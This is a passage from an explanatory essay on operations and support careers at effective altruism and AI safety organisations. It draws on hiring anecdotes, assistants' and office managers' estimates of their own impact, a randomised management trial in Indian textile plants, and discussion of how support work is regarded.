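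The job board also leaves out jobs that employers fill privately, which probably affects senior jobs most, according to the analysis. 80,000 Hours, which recommends operations careers, decides which jobs to include. To measure scarcity, employers would have to record how long each job stayed open, how many candidates met their standard, and how much better the successful candidate was than the runner-up.

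### Hundreds of applicants and nobody to hire

Kairos and Constellation give some applicant figures, based on their own hiring and on anecdotes from other organisations. Research jobs attract dozens of qualified people. Other jobs may attract hundreds of applications, but often no more than five come from people who meet the core requirements, and sometimes none do. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, almost none of the hundreds of people who apply for many generalist jobs meet the employer's expectations.

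The two agree, but this is weak confirmation. The review's author, who had been in the field for four months, called this evidence anecdotal and warned that the whole review relied heavily on a few people and organisations that publish a lot.

Employers can have many applicants and still face a shortage because the jobs require an unusual combination of qualities. Kairos and Constellation list strong commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence, and senior jobs also require years of management experience. According to the review, employers mostly have to choose between committed junior candidates and experienced people who lack that commitment.

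One organisation received 670 applications for a single job running special projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of those applicants had enough experience and a tenth knew the field well. If experience and knowledge of the field were unrelated, about seven people would have both. If a third of them did well in a work test, the employer would have about two candidates. The number would be lower if the people who knew the field were mostly young. Another 670 applications from people with neither quality would only take up the employer's time. Employers report that AI-written applications are a growing problem.

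Some operations jobs don't require this combination. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes or developing staff. Employers can usually fill hard ops jobs with professionals from outside the field, much as 80,000 Hours found in 2020. An accountant therefore has less reason than a programme manager who knows the field well to expect the next-best candidate to be weak.

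80,000 Hours describes a "chicken and egg" problem for senior generalists. Recruiters want evidence that a candidate makes good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make such decisions. Experienced applicants often get a vague rejection early because they haven't shown enough knowledge of the field or the hiring organisation's priorities. Recruiters often rely on referrals and people they meet at conferences, which puts busy professionals with families at a disadvantage.

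In interviews published in 2026, thirteen applicants with an average of 15 years' experience said that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had attempted. One went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described questions about candidates' values, such as which events they had attended, that mainly tested familiarity with the community. Some employers preferred to leave a job empty rather than risk a bad hire.

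Most of the applicants came forward after the interviewers published an article about problems in AI safety hiring, so they were probably more likely than others to have struggled. The interviewers were also trying to enter the field themselves. But the interviewers also spoke to seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists, and one hiring manager reported routinely finding at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage.

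That is far more than the five or fewer that Kairos and Constellation describe. Employers may have counted candidates at different stages of hiring, since some look good on paper but then do poorly. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

How far employers could ease the shortage themselves depends largely on how long newcomers need to learn about AI safety. In the interviewers' earlier conversations with AI safety organisations, several people thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and reported that the hire had made it much more efficient.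 A reader who had run a small AI safety group was sceptical, and thought that learning so quickly would take a lot of individual mentoring, which employers rarely provide. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that its author became a fieldbuilder through a six-month fellowship and couldn't imagine making the move from outside the field without something like it.

In the example of the 670 applicants, an employer willing to teach newcomers about the field could consider all 67 people with enough experience. If a third of them did well in the work test, it would have 22 candidates instead of two. Hiring any one of them would make less difference than filling a job that would otherwise stay empty. But an employer that leaves a job empty might have done better to train one of the newcomers months earlier, if its senior staff had the time.

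The Generator Residency should provide some evidence on how quickly people can learn the work. Kairos and Constellation scheduled the first one for June to August 2026, and hoped most residents who wanted jobs would have full-time roles at impactful organisations within a year of finishing. If employers hire them, a few months of training may be enough for junior generalists. However, the organisers chose promising people, some of whom would have found jobs anyway. The result would be weaker evidence about senior roles, for which employers also want years of management experience.

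## What support staff report about their effect and their standing

A few assistants and an office manager have published estimates of how much value they added, and others have described how colleagues and outsiders regard support work. These accounts describe what happens once someone is in the job, which leaders' valuations and hiring records reveal little about.

### Estimates by assistants and employers

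Matthew van der Merwe was research assistant and project manager to Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, from 2018 to 2020. Ord was then writing *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival. Van der Merwe worked on the book's quality, schedule and promotion, and took over tasks that Ord would otherwise have done. He estimated, very roughly, that he had added 5–25% to the book's impact and freed 10–33% of Ord's time. Because Ord had already committed to the book, van der Merwe expected that more of his own effect came from carrying out plans than from helping to make them.

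Before becoming Ord's assistant, van der Merwe had planned to spend two years on his own research projects. He expected Ord's book to have a large impact, X, and thought he could add about 0.1X. He doubted that he could find and finish a project worth that much in two years. This reasoning leaves out the assistant Ord might otherwise have hired. If that person would have added 0.07X, van der Merwe's projects needed to beat only 0.03X plus whatever good the other assistant would have done elsewhere.

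He also thought that working closely with Ord had put him a few years ahead of where independent research would have left him, which he hadn't expected. This advantage probably doesn't extend to most support roles. 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, the current version of Todd and Duda's article, advises aspiring researchers not to start in operations, because the move into research doesn't normally work.

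Tanya Singh told Wiblin and Harris that she saved Nick Bostrom about an hour a day, half of which he would have spent making decisions. She called the numbers "very wishy washy handwavy" and suspected that Bostrom would have found a way to cope without her. If he worked ten hours a day, an extra hour would be 10%, the same as 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb.

Singh also thought she could free more than eight hours a day of researchers' time across FHI, where she supported between 10 and 20 people. By her figures, most of the hours she saved were other researchers', not Bostrom's. He would account for most of her effect only if an hour of his time were worth more than seven hours of his colleagues' time. She described a failure as well, when she and a researcher spent two hours trying to connect his laptop to a printer.

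*To PA or not to PA?*, a 2022 guide by assistants who had supported seven clients, gives a wider range, estimating that a good full-time assistant generally makes a client 10–100% more productive. An employer commented that an executive assistant made their work worth 110–200% of what it would be without one. This is the same range, but it is weak confirmation because the employer was replying to the guide.

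Saving time was only a small part of the assistant's benefit to the employer. The employer could stop checking email every hour and concentrate for longer, knowing that someone else would catch anything important. The assistant also helped the employer turn down requests. The employer suspected that doing 20% more work could produce more than 20% more value, because the most widely read books get far more readers than books that are only slightly worse. But some of the highest-performing people the employer knew had no executive assistant, which the employer saw as evidence against their estimate.

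Jonathan Michel managed Trajan House, an Oxford office that housed FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several similar organisations. In an early 2022 survey, 50 people estimated how many extra productive hours a week they got from working there, and the average was 5.9. Between 50 and 80 people used the office regularly, so Michel put the total at more than 400 hours a week. At $50 an hour, that is over $1 million a year. But at the survey average, the total passes 400 hours only if at least 68 people benefit. With 50 people, it is 295 hours a week, worth about $770,000 a year.

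The survey also asked about the office as a whole, including its desks, food and company, rather than about the manager. Michel contrasts a great office with a mediocre one that provides space and perhaps some basic food. If a mediocre office would have given people 4 of the 5.9 hours, a great one would add 1.9 hours each, or 95 hours a week for 50 people. Michel would share the credit for those hours with receptionists and facilities staff, but 95 hours is still more than two full working weeks. The job could therefore be worth doing even if his estimate is far too high.

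The value of those hours depends on who is in the building, which can change quickly. According to *Trajan House current goals and updates* (2026), FHI and three other organisations are former tenants, and the office is now mainly a base for the Centre for Effective Altruism and the research group Forethought.

In late 2022, a forum user sought estimates more widely, asking 75 people at organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended and 259 members of an online forecasting group how cost-effective an extra operations role was compared with an average extra role. The user received only 11 estimates. The median ratio was about 4.5, although one answer implied an average above 1,000.

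The user had expected a ratio near 1, since an organisation that gets more from operations posts should create more of them until the advantage disappears. A reader suggested that organisations might be paying operations staff too little, or that the posts might be valuable but easy to fill, which would keep pay low. If the posts are easy to fill, the ratio reflects the value of getting the work done and gives little reason for any particular person to do it.

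Many of the people who made these estimates had reasons to want them high. Michel was recruiting his successor, and the people who wrote the guide were helping assistants find clients. An assistant who saved nobody any time has less reason to write about it, so the published cases are probably better than average. Nobody compared the same researcher's output with and without an assistant, or with two different assistants. There seems to be no controlled study of support staff in effective altruism or AI safety.

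### A randomised trial in Indian textile plants

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gathered controlled evidence from a very different kind of workplace, in a randomised trial with 17 textile firms around Mumbai. The firms had about 270 employees each and 28 plants between them. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, summarises the design in *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at all the firms' plants, then four months helping the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms adopt 38 standard practices, such as keeping the factory floor tidy and reviewing quality defects every day. The other six firms got only the diagnosis and some light advice afterwards.

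Bloom and colleagues (2013) found that in the first year, productivity at the plants that received the full treatment rose by 16.6% and quality defects fell by about half. They estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. *Does Management Matter?*, an earlier working paper (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011), put the productivity gain at 11% and estimated that the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, which is less than the estimated extra profit from one plant in a year.

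The comparison plants show roughly what would have happened without the extra help, which none of the self-estimates do. But the sample was small and the firms were volunteers. The consultants offered free help to 66 firms, and only 17 accepted. Those that refused mostly said they didn't need it or that it would take too much of senior managers' time. Bloom and colleagues found no significant observable differences between the firms that took part and those that didn't.

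The result is hard to apply to a research institute or a charity. Good research is harder to count than a textile plant's cloth and defects. The plants also had a lot of room for improvement, since 19% of their workforce was checking and mending faulty cloth.

Most importantly, the trial compared extensive help with very little help, but an applicant needs to know how much better they would be than the runner-up. In the earlier formula, the trial gives evidence about m but not m − m0. The consultants were also outsiders, so the trial doesn't support the idea that only committed insiders can improve how an organisation runs.

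A later study further supports that idea. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the trial (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Two of the reasons people gave most often were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. So outsiders can introduce a good system, but it may not last unless someone stays to run it. This fits Todd and Duda's concern that less committed staff are more likely to leave.

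### How people regard support work

In 80,000 Hours' article on operations, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes people with operations skills who see their own work as easily replaceable and "a little bit second-tier". He thinks they are very wrong. He is not talking about colleagues looking down on them.

Several commenters on *To PA or not to PA?* described assistants' work as low-status, and one wrote that "the crew will never get the glory of the cast". The same person added that avoiding attention can be a relief.

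80,000 Hours also points out that people take operations work for granted when it goes well, but everyone notices a mistake. Singh told Wiblin and Harris that it is hard to boast about making a process 0.2% better, and that few colleagues will appreciate what it took. A US Navy reservist who worked in an operations centre made a related point about blame. Mistakes such as a botched payroll are hard to undo and can happen at any hour, so operations staff are never fully off duty.

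Low pay can make low status worse. Abraham Rowe, who had no trouble hiring operations staff for remote jobs, thought in 2022 that office-based ones would look unattractive to students because they offered relatively low pay and status and were mostly in very expensive cities such as San Francisco and London. A student comparing salaries in San Francisco would have a strong reason to choose technical work instead. *To PA or not to PA?* reports an average starting salary of £50,600 across five recent advertisements for full-time assistant jobs. It gives no figure for researchers, so this average doesn't show whether assistants earned less.

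The policy worker who asked in 2022 whether operations staff had become scarce again also criticised 80,000 Hours' list of priority paths, because five of the nine titles contained the word "research" and the list did nothing to convey the value of operations skills. The list shows which work 80,000 Hours was promoting at the time. It could have affected what readers admired, but it doesn't measure how much they respected operations staff.

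Some people in support roles had a much better experience. Tara Mac Aulay told Wiblin and Harris that she had expected operations to be a low-status job that people thought anyone could do, but her colleagues at the Centre for Effective Altruism constantly gave her positive feedback because she made their jobs easier every day. Michel also found the people in his office extremely appreciative. Rethink Priorities reported that nobody had left its operations team and that the staff were consistently happy, though it was advertising operations jobs at the time. Mac Aulay later ran her organisation, so her experience may not be typical either.

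These accounts are compatible with the complaints if recognition depends on the audience. Mac Aulay's colleagues benefited from her work directly, but she said much of it was invisible to other people. Van der Merwe found that jobs like his were fairly highly regarded within effective altruism but sounded "a bit baffling" to everyone else. In its 2026 review of AI safety roles, 80,000 Hours says research often gets more acclaim than operations or strategy work, especially outside the employee's own organisation.

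80,000 Hours calls it "a mistake" to praise operations staff less than researchers, because operations and strategy roles do a great deal of good and can raise a whole team's output. That is a good argument if acclaim should follow impact. But people may praise researchers more because they can read a paper and see who wrote it. The same review notes that managers can't easily point to finished work that demonstrates their judgement. If outsiders have never heard of an operations director, that doesn't necessarily mean they have a low opinion of the job.

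### Direct work and support

The complaint about status depends on a distinction between doing the work and supporting it that isn't clear at the Against Malaria Foundation, where delivering bed nets is both an operational task and the charity's whole purpose.

80,000 Hours' article on operations uses "direct" in two senses, which can confuse readers. It argues that people suited to "direct work roles" could do much more good in them than by earning to give, and it counts operations jobs among those roles. But Bourgon, in the same article, uses "direct" for policy work as opposed to operations. An office manager at an AI safety charity therefore does direct work compared with a donor, but support work compared with a researcher. A reader who misses the difference could wrongly conclude that 80,000 Hours ranks operations below direct work.

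The meaning of "operations" also depends on the employer. Singh said that at FHI it covered everything except research, whereas in online retail it means supply chains and logistics. Companies often turn functions such as marketing into separate departments once they are large enough. Someone doing the same tasks could therefore be in operations at one organisation and have a more specific title at another.

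Broad labels can mislead applicants too. A commenter in *What is operations management* objected to treating operations and assistant work as the same thing. The commenter had seen job ads for "operations managers" whose duties included handling the boss's calendar and email, and thought anyone who took a manager's job and got these tasks would be frustrated.

Like support work, research often does good through other people, so the difference between the two is partly one of degree. For example, a paper on how to train safer AI systems prevents no harm until a developer uses it.

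Calling support staff "multipliers" helps explain why behind-the-scenes work matters, and Singh found it inspiring to think that she was freeing Bostrom to do more research. But if she is a multiplier, the value of her work depends on the value of his, so anyone who thinks less of Bostrom's research must also think less of her contribution, however well she did her job. People can reasonably consider this when choosing whom to work for, but it is a poor way to judge how much respect a colleague deserves.

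The word can also hide what support staff achieve in their own right, as Mac Aulay's objection to the time-saving account suggests. Van der Merwe gave the example of Richard Kahn, who was a research assistant to the economist John Maynard Keynes for many years. Keynes praised him for criticizing and improving his work, but economists also usually credit Kahn with the idea of the fiscal multiplier, that an increase in government spending can raise national income by more than the amount spent. Counting only what Kahn added to Keynes's output would leave out this important idea.

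### Whether lower status keeps good people away

Even if support work has lower status, that may not be why people avoid it. One expert found programme manager jobs hard to fill, but 80,000 Hours doesn't report why they attracted less interest than research. Some people may enjoy research more. The experienced manager who decided against applying for many senior operations jobs objected mainly to routine work and a lack of say in strategy, neither of which more public praise would have fixed.

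Another forum user, who thought operations did have low status, listed other reasons people avoid it. They may not know what it involves, worry that it will hold back their development, or have heard that other work is needed more. The user was puzzled to keep meeting people who wanted to do community building but not operations, since perhaps 50–70% of starting a community-building organisation is operations work. If the user is right, some people turn down tasks called operations that they would accept as community building. This could be because operations has low status, or because they don't know what the term means.

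Interest in operations grew after 80,000 Hours recommended it in 2018, which suggests that an influential organisation's approval can change what people apply for. But the article also told readers that the jobs existed and that employers were struggling to fill them, so approval may not have been the main cause. A survey of people who considered both operations and research and chose research would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have done one.

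If status does put people off, whether it does harm depends on what they would do instead. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben produce 17 together if she runs operations and he does research, but only 13 if they swap. If Ann chooses research because people admire it more, they lose 4. But if she would produce only 3 in operations, the same as Ben, they would produce 11 with her in operations and 13 with her in research, so choosing research for its status would do no harm.

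Low status might even help employers by discouraging people who would be bad at the job. *To PA or not to PA?* warns that assistant work is "not a role for big egos", and that people who aren't content to help someone else succeed will struggle to do it well. But wanting recognition doesn't make someone bad at finance or event planning, so this applies less to many other operations jobs.

A commenter on the guide argued that people who care little about status might be unusually well placed to do good as assistants. This follows from the counterfactual reasoning if the role's low status puts off other strong candidates.

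Low status may later hurt the careers of people who don't mind it, because recognition also helps with getting the next job. 80,000 Hours names several operations staff who rose quickly, including Bourgon and Mac Aulay, but attributes this partly to how fast their organisations were growing. Someone who spends five years supporting one person at an organisation that isn't growing may have little to show an employer who has never heard of that person or the organisation.
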